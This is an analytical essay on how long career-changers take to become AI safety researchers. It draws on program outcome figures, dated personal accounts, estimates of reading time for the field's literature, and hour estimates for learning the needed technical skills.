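We can learn little about applicants as a whole from the outcomes of those MATS accepted. If 80% of the 120 accepted applicants end up working in AI safety, as with earlier alumni, that is 96 people. The success rate for all 2,200 applicants would then be about 4% if none of the other 2,080 ever enter the field, and about 99% if all of them do. Some rejected applicants do find another way in, but the MATS alumni figures would be the same however many did.

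BlueDot's 2022 course gives a better picture of ordinary newcomers because it admitted 342 of 450 applicants, but even its applicants had already heard of AI alignment and were willing to spend weeks studying it. After two years, about a third of participants had moved into the field, compared with roughly four-fifths of MATS alumni in the surveys and announcements. Selection must explain part of that gap, and the better training and contacts at MATS may also contribute, but the two effects can't be separated using these figures.

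We also don't know how people would have fared without the programs. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done otherwise, allowing more than one answer, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% a job at a technology company outside alignment. The first group might have become competent researchers anyway, perhaps more slowly. At ARENA, eight of the 26 participants in the summer of 2026 came from AI safety work or fellowships, so their five weeks there don't measure how long they took to enter the field.

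MATS could learn more about its effect by following applicants who narrowly missed a place, since they should closely resemble those who narrowly got one. If both groups found research jobs about equally soon, the program would be saving its marginal fellows very little time. This comparison would leave out weaker applicants and people who study alone and never apply to a program. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 fellowship alumni, lists two even more basic questions as open: how many alumni remain in the field after one, two or three years, and how many would have entered it without a fellowship.

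## Newcomers' own accounts of their time

Some newcomers have published dated accounts of their attempts to become alignment researchers. These accounts cover the months before and between programs, as well as failed projects and rejected applications, but few of the newcomers logged their hours.

### Jay Bailey's 17 months

Jay Bailey has written one of the fullest accounts, in two posts about a year apart. He had worked as a software engineer for three and a half years and had a computer science degree that included little mathematics. His only experience of machine learning was half of an online course, done in his spare time. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, agreed to pay him 75% of his salary as a contractor to study alignment, plus the cost of tutors and computing.

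In *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* (2022), Bailey reviewed the first five months of a six-month study grant. He had hoped for about 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20, with a range of 15 to 30, or roughly 430 hours in total. Some of those hours fell outside the grant because his MATS fellowship had already begun. After five months he still owed six to eight weeks of study, so about two to four weeks must have gone to MATS.

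His list of what he did in that time can be sorted as follows.

| Activity | What Bailey did |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Calculus ("poorly"), a first course in linear algebra, basic probability, a few chapters of a probability textbook |
| Machine learning | Reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms and wrote an explainer on one, did about 75% of a bootcamp's curriculum, built a transformer (the type of network behind language models) |
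| Alignment reading | Two courses, several series of forum posts, John Wentworth's workshops at MATS |
| Research | Reproduced some published language model results and did some basic original work, all at MATS |

Bailey gives no hours for any of these, so the 430 hours can't be divided among the rows. Counting the items wouldn't help, since a linear algebra course could easily take longer than several of the others combined.

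He had expected to need a full linear algebra course before using PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks, but this was "very far from true". Advice from people at the labs he wanted to join helped him cut the mathematics he had planned to do first. He also dropped a plan to go deeper into reinforcement learning and studied transformers instead, and thinks he probably wouldn't have got into the fellowship otherwise.

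MATS's site lists Bailey in its summer 2022 program, but judging by his own posts, he attended the following winter. He wrote the first post shortly before leaving for two months in Berkeley. By the end of the fellowship he had decided what to work on next, and he dates that decision to two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

Bailey writes in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* that the fellowship went less well than he had hoped. His mentor's projects weren't ready when the fellows arrived. While they waited, Bailey and another fellow ran a small experiment and wrote it up in a day or two, but the mentor asked them not to publish it. Bailey also spent time on mathematics, which he later called counterproductive for someone whose strength was engineering. In his first post, he had planned to do even more of it, about an hour a day.

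Bailey then moved into mechanistic interpretability. He applied to MATS again, under Neel Nanda, but struggled to keep up with his partner in a two-week research trial and gave up on it. By then he had accepted six months of funding for an interpretability project. He found it hard to get started and blamed his own productivity, until he and his collaborator, Joseph Bloom, found a better arrangement in which Bloom did the analysis and Bailey took over engineering tasks that would otherwise have slowed Bloom down.

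At the end of 2023 the UK government's AI task force hired Bailey to work on evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can do. He had previously turned down a place with a MATS mentor who worked on evaluations, because he doubted that governments would care about the results. He stayed for eighteen months at the task force, which became the AI Security Institute.

He took about 17 months to get from the start of the grant to the job. The first post covers only five of those months, less than a third, and about ten came after the fellowship. He was still learning during those ten months, and he couldn't have joined the task force much earlier because the British government set it up only after he had left Berkeley.

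### Two quicker routes

Nate Soares studied for about as many hours as Bailey did in those five months, but had a full-time research job less than eight months after he began. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, he describes studying mathematical logic from August 11 to December 12, 2013, while working as a programmer at Google. He estimates that he studied for slightly under 500 hours in total, with 30 to 40 hours in most weeks and 5 to 15 hours a week in November.

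In that time Soares read all or part of seven textbooks, along with papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that then concentrated on the mathematics of alignment. At a MIRI workshop in December he helped discover a new result. MIRI made him an unpaid research associate, and then a full-time researcher on April 1, 2014. About a year after the workshop, he reported having written twelve papers, nine of them as the main author.

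Soares averaged about 28 hours a week on top of a full-time job, compared with Bailey's 20 on a grant. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since most of Bailey's hours were concentrated work and Soares counted all his study time. Soares found the pace stressful and says his performance at Google fell from "exemplary" to "good".

Soares's hours alone don't explain why he was hired so much sooner. He had won regional mathematics competitions at school, and his computer science degree had covered many of the foundations. He was also aiming at a single employer, MIRI, with a well-defined set of topics, although he thought two of his seven books had little bearing on its research. Few people could follow the same route now, because technical research has become a much smaller part of MIRI's work (Duleba, 2026, *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*).

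*Some personal reflections on the last year, and some thoughts for next* is a neuroscientist's account of leaving academia around the start of 2024. A year later, the neuroscientist had produced a main research result and co-founded Simplex, a research organization. This may be the fastest route to a research agenda of one's own, counting from the first day of full-time safety work.

But the neuroscientist had already spent more than a decade in research. The result came from applying computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of how processes store information. The neuroscientist had read about it about ten years earlier and tried several times to apply it to brain data, without success. Support from PIBBSS, a program that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, and a collaborator who knew the theory well made the result possible. Raising money took longer than the neuroscientist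 had expected.

### Months spent reading, thinking or on one long project

James Lucassen had worked at MIRI for a year when his contract ended in about September 2023. He wanted to find out whether MIRI was right that other people's alignment research had little chance of success. As he recalls in *Retrospective 12 [sic] months since MIRI*, he planned to read, think and talk to people until the end of the month, then stop and reconsider. When the deadline came, he decided he needed only a little more thinking. Two months later he had almost stopped working and dreaded sitting down at his desk.

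Lucassen got out of this by applying for anything that would teach him experimental skills. In January 2024 he went to the ARENA bootcamp in London, where he easily worked ten hours a day. He explained his half-formed ideas to other participants until one of them became a workable project, and a researcher from Apollo Research helped him build a first version in a weekend. He then led two rounds of projects at SPAR and got a job in AI security research during the second, about ten months after leaving MIRI.

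He thinks he could have planned the three stalled months better, but the ideas he took to London came partly from that period. It is unclear from his account whether the bootcamp would have helped as much if he had arrived without those ideas.

A senior software developer describes a longer delay in *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*. At the start of 2022, the developer planned to become a research engineer at an AI lab within six months. More than two years later, the developer had taken part in ARENA and MATS, co-written a conference workshop paper and won a bounty from the UK's AI Security Institute, but did not report having such a job.

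Some of the delay had nothing to do with learning AI. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the developer emigrated that summer while trying to study. The developer also read the literature too slowly because their English wasn't good enough. They regret spending so much time on theory when engineering suited them better, and advise spending 60% of the time on theory and 40% on practice, rather than 90% and 10%. These percentages are advice rather than a record, but none of the other writers gives a closer account of how they divided their time.

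The developer counted the hours on one project, which began at AI Safety Camp in 2023. It took 453 hours over 10 to 12 months, or about 10 hours a week. The developer thinks the team should have published what it had when the camp ended, because the extra months didn't improve the results. The bounty took a few hours to apply for and about three weeks to complete, and the developer considers it a more significant outcome than MATS or ARENA. The developer may have finished it that quickly because of what the earlier programs had taught.

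Alex Altair also began with a short project that grew. In 2022, after an introductory course, he gave himself four weeks to work out what "optimization" means, which matters for describing AI systems that pursue goals. At the end of the year he was still writing up the answer and expected to need several more months. He says in *My first year in AI alignment* that the work cleared up his own confusion, but that nobody had told him they could use it in their research.

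Altair had studied mathematics and physics and preferred theory. He had no mentor or regular collaborator, and didn't know whether to spend half a year on mathematics textbooks or learn more machine learning. An attention problem also limited his hours. He could work if he paid someone to sit beside him, so each extra hour depended on finding someone. A year in his account could therefore contain far fewer working hours than a year in Soares's.

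### People who gave up

Richard Möhn spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher before he stopped in March 2020. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) lists what he did, with dates. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in southern Japan, far from where most alignment researchers work. He spent a year as a research student from April 2016, then worked part-time until the end of 2018, with several months on something else. Only nine of the 48 months were funded, by a grant from Paul Christiano. Two other funds then rejected his applications.

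Möhn blamed his failure on several things, and he changed his mind about which mistake was the biggest. Within weeks of the post, he wrote that he should have spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning rather than trying to produce results and get hired. Job applications had taken him up to a week each. By December 2020, he thought that starting with projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area, so that each project built on the last. He also wondered whether he should have stayed with programming languages, which already interested him.

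Möhn had studied the basics of machine learning three times and was afraid of forgetting them again. He thought a patient mentor in 2016 would have helped him a great deal. One reader suggested that he could have worked as a machine learning engineer elsewhere for a year or two, then joined a safety team. Möhn agreed and couldn't remember why he had dismissed the idea.

People who leave alignment research sometimes return, and a survey taken in between would count them as having left. Another reader told Möhn that he had decided around 2004 or 2005 that he wasn't cut out for alignment research, became a software engineer, and returned to the subject in 2017 as a serious hobby.

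People trying to enter other kinds of AI safety work have had similar trouble. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* (2026) is a software developer's account of leaving the field for AI policy in early 2023. The developer took a master's degree in Canada, graduated in October 2025, and then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy and for jobs at research organizations. The developer got no interviews and gave up in 2026. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months of volunteering and study alongside paid work as a web designer. Marais had some promising leads but no paid safety work. Neither person was aiming for a research job, so the time they spent shouldn't count towards an estimate for researchers.

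### Newcomers still on the way

Some of the most recent accounts come from people who are still learning. Duleba began full-time technical work on January 1, 2026, after managing MIRI's communications team. She had a strong background in software engineering but lacked other knowledge she needed, so she has mostly been studying. Her job is to understand Wentworth's research, and a few hours of his explanations give her about a week of material to work through. He has never properly written down much of what he knows, and she plans to write it up before starting what she calls the real work.

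*August Recap 2025* (Montoya, 2025) describes the second month of a career change. Montoya had been a data scientist for two years but felt short of research skills. Montoya spent August studying ARENA's material, reproducing work from MATS, and starting a master's course.

Even people with research training can find gaps in their preparation. *job diary* (2026) is by a doctoral student due to graduate in May 2026, who wrote in February that alignment jobs were "super challenging" to find. The student had learned from training language models how much the work depends on engineering. *Reflection on First (Likely) Publication* (2025) describes how its author read and discussed many recent AI safety papers before starting a first research project, then found research much less orderly than expected.

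### The accounts side by side

The table leaves out the policy and design careers and the briefest accounts. Some start dates are approximate, because the writers give a season or count back from the date of the post.

| Writer and background | Start | Endpoint | Months | Hours, if given | What the writer says cost time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey, software engineer | Study grant, mid-2022 | Government job, end of 2023 | About 17 | About 430 in the first 5 months | Unneeded mathematics, work that didn't suit him |
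| Soares, software engineer | Study, August 2013 | Full-time research job, April 2014 | Under 8 | Just under 500 in the first 4 months | Two less relevant books |
| Simplex co-founder, neuroscientist | Full-time work, about January 2024 | Main result and new organization | 12 | Not given | Raising money |
| Lucassen, former MIRI contractor | End of contract, about September 2023 | AI security job, summer 2024 | About 10 | Not given | Reading and thinking without a decision |
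| Senior developer | Career change, early 2022 | No lab job reported by 2024 | Over 24 | 453 on one project | Too much theory, one long project |
| Altair, software engineer, studied mathematics and physics | Course, early 2022 | None by the end of 2022 | Over 11 | Not given | Attention problem, little feedback |
| Möhn, computer science graduate | Research student, April 2016 | Left, March 2020 | 48 | Not given | Seeking jobs and results too early, changing areas |
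| Duleba, software engineer | Full-time work, January 2026 | None yet | Under 12 | Not given | Filling gaps in her background |

Averaging the months in these eight accounts would make little sense. Only three of the eight people got a job, while the others stopped, founded something or were still trying. Lucassen's count also starts after he had already worked in the field for a year. Adding more accounts wouldn't give a typical duration either, because nobody knows how many newcomers never write one.

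The accounts are more useful for showing the order of events. Bailey and Lucassen both found work after moving away from a kind of research that had stopped going well, and both took months to admit that it had. The accounts also show that initial plans are a poor guide to the total time needed. The developer's six months became more than two years, and Altair's four-week project took most of a year.

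The writers disagree about preparation. Bailey and the developer think they spent too long on mathematics or theory, while Möhn at first thought he had learned too little before starting projects. They may all be right about themselves, since Bailey and the developer were experienced engineers looking for engineering work, whereas Möhn was trying to do independent research without a good grounding in machine learning. But none of them could try the alternative, and Möhn changed his mind more than once, so such explanations are uncertain even when the dates are reliable.

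A reader of Bailey's second post thanked him for including his failures, because people usually see only the projects that worked. Bailey replied that this was his main reason for writing it. He had loosely planned to leave the field if he couldn't get a job and failed twice to get funding. When Möhn left, he had no job and two of his grant applications had been rejected, so under Bailey's plan he would have left at about the same time.

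## How much time goes to finding and understanding the literature

Most newcomers, including Jay Bailey, don't record how long they spend reading. Many complain about the literature, some because they can't find the right text, others because they can't understand it or don't know whether its claims still hold. A search engine helps only with finding texts, so a newcomer who uses one may still struggle with a paper for a day or build on a result that later work has overturned.

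### Finding the right text

Newcomers can't rely on journals, because alignment researchers often publish elsewhere. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) tried to gather the whole literature. They found 707 alignment papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, and 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site. Their collection also included 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal websites, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, and 23 books.

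The team thinks alignment researchers spread their work out like this to exchange ideas quickly, and that newcomers find the literature hard to navigate as a result. It didn't measure this difficulty, but cites two forum posts as evidence, one of them John Wentworth's guide to independent research. The counts show that the texts are scattered, but not how long a newcomer needs to find the useful ones.

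The search should be easier for someone who has already chosen a topic. Kirchner and colleagues sorted 3,201 papers and forum posts into five groups based on their titles and abstracts. The group closest to today's work on language models contained 593 articles, or 19%. In the group on the foundations of alignment, three authors accounted for up to 35% of the 988 articles, so a newcomer could cover much of that subject by reading those three. But someone new to the field may not know that these topics exist, and the team says the number of groups was partly a subjective choice.

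In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organization that advised newcomers, asked people interested in the field what information they were missing and what would help them. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas than people in industry were. People in industry were more interested in jobs, internships and fellowships. Only 27 academics and 38 people from industry answered the question about missing information. Academics may also ask for reading lists because that is how they would approach any new subject.

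One of the organizers later recalled that many respondents had asked for help that already existed. The organizer had forgotten the exact share but thought it was between 20% and 70%. That range is too wide to be very useful, but even at the low end, one respondent in five needed a pointer to an existing resource rather than a new one. The organizer also guessed that about half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, so many of them may have only just become interested.

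The organizer's replies to individual requests show that some people were asking for resources that already existed. One person wanted a reading list, and there were several to choose from. Another wanted a searchable, regularly updated database of AI safety papers, which also existed. Someone else asked for an online course with quizzes, and there was one, but its creators had run out of money before finishing it. The organizer also knew of a good map of the field, but not whether anyone was keeping it up to date.

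### Understanding it

Chris Olah and Shan Carter argue in *Research Debt* (2017) that a field can become needlessly hard to learn when nobody explains or organizes earlier work well. They call the extra effort this requires of later learners research debt. Someone who puts more work into explaining an idea once can save every reader some of the work of understanding it. Because each reader has to understand the idea separately, a poor explanation wastes more effort in total as the audience grows.

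Olah and Carter model this with *N* researchers who all want to understand each other's ideas. Each spends *a* hours explaining their own work and *b* hours understanding the work of each of the other *N* − 1 people, for a total of *a* + *b*(*N* − 1) hours per person. In a field of 300 researchers, about the number that 80,000 Hours estimated for 2022, if *a* is 10 and *b* is 2, each person spends 608 hours, 598 of them on understanding other people's work. If everyone spent 20 hours on their explanations, and this halved the time needed to understand each one, the total would fall to 319 hours per person.

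In a field of 300 researchers, nobody really tries to understand the work of all 299 colleagues. Olah and Carter expect people to specialize when the effort becomes too great, which keeps the reading manageable but divides the field. Newcomers have a harder time because they must understand a lot before they can contribute anything, and they can't yet tell which specialty to choose.

Some of the difficulty arises because researchers haven't written down everything they know, so reading more carefully doesn't help much. Researchers often have a much better version of an idea in their heads than the one they have published. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a 2024 series of interviews with experts, found that many opinions about AI risk existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices. Researchers also leave out what they assume everyone knows. One newcomer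 recalled being confused by posts that didn't explain the background to their authors' research agendas, and clearing up much of the confusion by talking to people.

Few people fix the problem because the work is hard and poorly rewarded. Olah and Carter say that explaining an idea well can take as much effort and insight as discovering it, since the writer often has to find a better way of thinking about it. They also say people who want to do this work have no clear career path, and other researchers don't regard it as a real contribution.

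The argument is plausible, but Olah and Carter did not measure how much time a better explanation saves. They were also promoting *Distill*, the journal that published their essay, as a place to publish such explanations. Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*, a 2025 funding proposal for an online textbook, applies the same argument to alignment. Its creators wrote that newcomers each spend hours piecing together the same understanding from scattered explanations. They may well be right, but they had an interest in emphasizing the problem because they were asking for up to €183,000 to solve it.

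Newcomers have more help now than when Kirchner and colleagues described the field in 2022. The *AI Safety Atlas* is over 600 pages long, and courses that used it had more than 400 students in its first six months. *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025) brings together scattered work on how to test AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior. The Center for AI Safety also has a textbook, which covers safety engineering and complex systems in more depth than the *Atlas* does. If Olah and Carter are right, a newcomer today should need fewer hours than Bailey did to reach the same understanding of the basics.

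### Learning which claims still hold

Good explanations of the field go out of date. Nanda wrote in *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape* that he had spent a few months trying to get into the field, and that his confusion seemed common. He therefore spent about 20 hours on an overview for other newcomers and showed it to about 20 people. He published part of it, abandoned the rest, and now labels the document "extremely out of date".

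Some reading lists include warnings about old material. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used its *AI Futurism Reading List* for a strategy fellowship in 2026. The list marks one long report as "somewhat obsoleted" by newer items and a group of posts as "largely superseded", and encourages fellows to consider how well the authors' predictions have turned out. Nanda's *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* includes his own team's attempt to work out how language models store facts. He says that the attempt failed, and that it came before the popularity of sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a model's internal activity into simpler parts. A newcomer who found the work through a search engine might need hours to learn this.

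Someone has to write these notes and keep revising them. According to Manifund, updating one section of the *Atlas* takes at least 20 hours. With nine chapters of three to five sections each, a full revision would take at least 540 to 900 hours, or about 14 to 23 weeks of full-time work. The project had one full-time employee when it applied for funding, and by the time one person had revised the last chapter, the first might need revising again.

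No update can settle questions that experts still disagree on. The *Big Picture AI Safety* interviews found the field more divided on many important questions than an outsider might think. A newcomer may read a confident argument without realizing that many other researchers reject it. To find out, they need to read several authors who disagree, or ask someone who knows them.

### What researchers and newcomers said about reading

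In 2022, some of the people who built the Kirchner dataset surveyed alignment researchers about how they worked, to learn what AI tools to build. They received 22 responses. "Too many papers/posts to read" came first in their summary of the most frustrating bottlenecks. Respondents also complained that relevant papers were hard to find and slow to understand. One wanted a way to check whether somebody had already had the same idea under a different name.

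This is weaker evidence than it looks. The question's first example of a bottleneck was "too many papers to read," followed by slow writing and the difficulty of generating ideas. The summary lists the answers in the same order, so reading may have come first because the organizers already had it in mind. The summary also omits how many people mentioned each problem.

Two respondents said how much of their time they spent reading. One said about 10%, and the other said 20%, with 50% going to programming experiments. Conceptual researchers seemed to spend more time reading than on anything else, whereas programmers spent by far the most time writing and fixing code. Newcomers presumably have to read more than these respondents, who were already doing alignment research.

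In another 2022 survey, the host of AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, asked people to rate 24 sources of information on alignment, including books, papers, courses and conversations. Ninety-nine people rated the sources they had spent more than half an hour on, from 0 ("not at all" useful) to 4 ("extremely" useful). AI Safety Camp averaged 3.4, conversations with researchers at conferences 3.1, and the AGI Safety Fundamentals course 3.0. The best-rated book, *Superintelligence*, averaged 2.6. People trying to enter the field also rated the camp, the course and conversations above most texts.

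These ratings don't show that newcomers should read less. The course consisted largely of readings and discussion, so its high rating suggests that reading works well when someone else chooses the texts and readers can discuss them with others. Paid alignment researchers gave the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarized new work, an average of 3.2, slightly more than conversations. The ratings also ignore how long each activity takes. A camp that takes months could easily be less useful per hour than a newsletter someone reads in ten minutes.

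According to yams and colleagues, MATS fellows who were required to read the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and attend discussion groups valued this less than fellows who had a similar reading list as an option. Required seminars were also less popular than optional ones. Even when seminars and discussion groups were optional, attendance fell as the program went on and fellows gave more time to their research.

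The comparison is limited because MATS asked fellows how much they valued the readings but did not test what they had learned. The fellows were also different people in different programs, and only those who expected to benefit would have chosen the optional readings. Since MATS picks people who are nearly ready to do research, many of them may have already known the basics. The result is a good reason not to assign an introductory course to people about to begin a project, but it is weak evidence about people who have never read anything on alignment.

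One course may not be enough for a beginner. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers a survey of 61 people about the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship afterwards, but another common answer was more "reading and understanding".

None of these surveys gives the average time spent reading. The workflow survey asked how researchers divided their time, but its organizers published only a few individual answers. The podcast host asked how useful each source was, and AI Safety Support asked what people lacked. MATS and BlueDot Impact gave no figures on reading in their alumni reports. 80,000 Hours surveyed employers and reported their advice to publish work and meet people, but not how long successful applicants had spent reading.

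### How long the reading would take

Reading all 53,550,146 words of the Kirchner dataset would take roughly 4,460 hours at 200 words a minute, a reasonable speed for ordinary prose but a fast one for mathematics. At Bailey's pace of 20 hours a week, that is more than four years.

That total greatly overstates the size of the alignment literature, because it appears to include texts that the team collected only for comparison. These include more than 28,000 posts from LessWrong, which covers many subjects besides AI, and 1,000 papers on quantum physics. The Alignment Forum posts and the 707 alignment papers are a better measure of the core literature. If the average post has 2,000 words and the average paper has 8,000, together they contain about 9.9 million words and would take about 830 hours to read.

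Even this figure depends on what counts as alignment research. Kirchner and colleagues trained a program to recognize relevant papers, and it picked out another 4,621. Adding them would make the number of papers more than seven times as large. But in a test, the program scored an alignment paper above another AI paper only about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

An introduction takes far less time. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course lists 16 hours of material, not including the group discussions. The first unit accounts for 1 hour and 50 minutes of this. Units 2 to 6 take just over 14 hours, counting only one of the four options in unit 3, according to the outline in *Unit 1*, which gives a time for almost every part of them. Much of this time isn't spent reading. In one part of *Unit 2*, the main resources take only 25 of the 85 minutes, and exercises probably take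 most of the rest.

Other introductions are of similar length. Grey and Segerie put the reading time of *Chapter 01* of the *Atlas* at 94 minutes, plus 51 for an appendix. If all nine chapters were equally long, the main text would take about 14 hours. Redwood Research says each week of its four-week core list takes less than eight hours. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group, requires even less time, since participants have no work outside their weekly meetings.

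| What someone reads | Hours | Weeks at 20 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Main text of the *AI Safety Atlas* | About 14 | Under 1 |
| BlueDot Impact course, with exercises | About 16 | Under 1 |
| Redwood Research's core list | Under 32 | Under 2 |
| Alignment Forum posts and 707 papers, to early 2022 | About 830 | 41 |
| Whole Kirchner dataset | About 4,460 | 223 |

A newcomer who worked through the *Atlas*, the course and the Redwood list would need about 62 hours, or three weeks at Bailey's pace. Most people could skip some of this, because the three overlap and the Redwood list is mainly about strategy.

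Researchers also need to read papers on their particular topic, which are slower to read than a textbook. Reading fifty papers of 8,000 words each at 100 words a minute would take another 67 hours. That brings the total to about 130 hours, equal to 30% of the 430 that Bailey worked in his first five months. This total is a guess at a sensible amount of reading, and it leaves out time spent searching, rereading, and learning the mathematics or programming needed to follow a paper. Connectors, who have a long lead time, would need longer.

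In *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda advises people who want to study the insides of models to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting, which leaves at most two-thirds for reading papers and everything else. He thinks academics often make the mistake of spending months reading as many papers as possible before they write any code.

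Given these figures, reading probably doesn't have to take up most of the years that some newcomers report. But newcomers without guidance can easily spend much longer on it than necessary, because a course takes 16 hours and the core literature takes 830, and they have no obvious way to tell how much of that literature is worth reading.

### Whether AI has made it quicker

Kirchner and colleagues hoped software would help, and by 2022 they had built prototypes that could search their collection, compare articles and summarize long ones. Four years later, Corm, a former quantitative trader new to the field, still saw no good way to search for papers that used a particular technique or dataset. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes the month Corm spent trying to learn as much as possible about AI safety from scratch.

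Corm therefore had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, build a database. Claude began with about 350 papers, some of them from existing lists. Corm then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and Claude read and summarized the 3,000 or so that it confidently classified as AI safety. The database now has almost 4,000 papers. A person reading 200 words a minute would need about 2,700 hours to read them all, assuming 8,000 words per paper.

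Corm found the database helpful for planning projects and used it to choose datasets for one of them. This is good evidence that AI has made finding papers quicker, though it comes from one person who didn't report how many hours the database saved. A newcomer built something within a month that would have been far too much work to do alone by hand. But the database underrepresents blog posts, so a newcomer interested in theory would miss much of what Kirchner and colleagues found on the Alignment Forum.

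It is less clear whether newcomers can use AI to decide what to trust. Claude scored the papers for novelty and usefulness, but Corm advises readers not to rely much on the scores. Corm also thinks most of the papers contribute little of substance. That may be true, but it is hard to judge after a month in the field. Qu, Li and colleagues reviewed the use of AI in research up to April 2026 and found that even the best models could miss hidden errors and were unreliable at judging novelty. Models have improved since then, so this may already be less of a problem.

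AI may also help newcomers indirectly, by helping the people who write for them. The *Atlas* team says it can't keep up with new research without AI. The team used AI to analyze hundreds of sources for the chapter on testing models and parts of the chapter on risks. Students rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.7 for the older ones, but the writers had also become more experienced.

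Elsevier, a scientific publisher that sells AI tools to researchers, reports in *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* that 58% of researchers in a survey thought AI already saved them time. The figure covers every research task and many fields, so it doesn't measure how much time alignment newcomers save on reading.

AI has also given people more to read. One respondent to the 2022 workflow survey worried that if writing became easier, people would publish more half-formed thoughts and good material would be harder to find. Something like this has since happened in computer science. Tay reports in *Are AI Tools Killing Review Articles?* that arXiv received an "unmanageable influx" of review articles in the subject, many "little more than annotated bibliographies", because language models had made them so easy to write. arXiv now accepts these articles only after a journal or conference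 has accepted them. Newcomers would naturally look for review articles first, and they can spend an afternoon on a bad one before they know enough to notice its faults.

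## How much time goes to technical skills

Most newcomers need to learn some mathematics, programming and machine learning before they can run experiments. Published estimates of how long this takes range from under 100 hours to more than 1,000. People who give low estimates tend to assume that newcomers already have some of these skills, and they count the hours only up to an earlier stage of learning.

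### The order in which people learn

*Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* is a 2022 guide for people who want to become research engineers through self-study. The first of its seven levels is an introduction to AI safety, which is mostly reading, and the other six are technical.

| Level | Skill | What the learner can do at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Programming | Write Python at the level of an introductory university course, test code and keep track of changes to it |
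| 3 | Mathematics and machine learning | Explain the common types of model, and train and evaluate a simple neural network |
| 4 | Deep learning (training large neural networks) | Write the core training algorithms from scratch and complete one to three projects of 10 to 20 hours each |
| 5 | Transformers | Build a small language model from scratch and adapt an existing one to a new task |
| 6 | Reproducing papers | Read a recent paper, implement its main technique and check its results |
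| 7 | Original experiments | Come up with a research question, test it and publish the result |

The guide's author thinks that people should start applying for jobs by the end of level 6, and that some will learn to design original experiments only after they are hired. Staff at most organizations doing experimental safety work told the author that strong engineering candidates can read a recent paper and implement it efficiently.

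Few people follow such an order strictly. One reader was studying mathematics, research engineering and AI safety at the same time. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Neel Nanda recommends starting with the skills that give the quickest feedback. He tells beginners to practice running and interpreting experiments before they worry about choosing good questions, because research taste takes much longer to develop. Until then, they can get a question from a mentor or extend an existing paper a little.

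### Hours for each level

The 2022 guide estimates very roughly that each of its seven levels takes at least 100 to 200 hours of focused work, or 700 to 1,400 hours in total. At 10 hours a week, that is 16 to 32 months. About half the time would go to reading and watching lectures and half to building and testing things, with more reading in the early levels.

The author had not yet become a research engineer or done everything in the guide. Every level also has the same range, which suggests that the estimate was a general impression and not based on separate evidence for each level. But Jay Bailey's record of his own study gives it some support. The guide's estimate for levels 1, 3, 4 and 5 is 400 to 800 hours in total, and Bailey covered much of that material and started level 6 in about 430 hours.

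The time needed for Level 6 is the hardest to estimate. Learners are supposed to reproduce at least five papers, and the author originally allowed 10 to 20 hours for each. A reader objected that one published reproduction had taken 220 hours, and that Google DeepMind's rough test for engineers allowed a few hundred. The author replied that the estimate was mostly made up and probably too low, and deleted it.

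However, the estimate for the whole level is still 100 to 200 hours, which leaves at most 20 to 40 hours per paper. At 220 hours each, five papers would take 1,100 hours, about as long as the other six levels combined. The author pointed out that papers vary widely. A new training method takes much longer to test than a technique for examining an already trained model, and reproducing one important graph is much quicker than reproducing every result.

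### Shorter estimates

A reader of one of Nanda's earlier guides asked him how long it takes to learn the basics of mechanistic interpretability. He guessed 10 to 40 hours for the machine learning prerequisites, 10 to 20 to build a transformer, 10 to 20 to learn the software for examining models, and 5 to 20 to learn about the field, for a total of 35 to 100 hours. Nanda said he was "extremely uncertain" and didn't want to put the figures in the guide, partly because people might feel bad if a step he put at under 20 hours took them 60.

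In his 2025 guide, Nanda allows a month for the basics and two to four weeks for practice projects. At 40 hours a week, that is about 170 hours for the basics and another 80 to 160 for the projects. He recommends that newcomers spend the first month writing a simple transformer and learning a few core techniques, such as the linear probe, a simple classifier that detects whether a model's internal activity represents some concept. Each practice project lasts one to five days. After those, he recommends working in sprints of one to two weeks and dropping a project at the end of a sprint unless it looks promising.

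The month is a limit, so it doesn't contradict his earlier guess. He sets it because he wants people to learn most of what they need while doing research. In *Neel Nanda's MATS Training Program 2023-24*, Nanda recommended that participants spend half of their initial training time writing code, a third reading or discussing papers, and a sixth at events.

Participants in the ARENA bootcamp spend 6 to 7 hours a day programming in pairs, according to a graduate's guide, *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*. That comes to 150 to 175 hours over five weeks, plus about 8 hours of preparation set by ARENA. At the same daily pace, the two-week bootcamp in OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) would take 60 to 70 hours.

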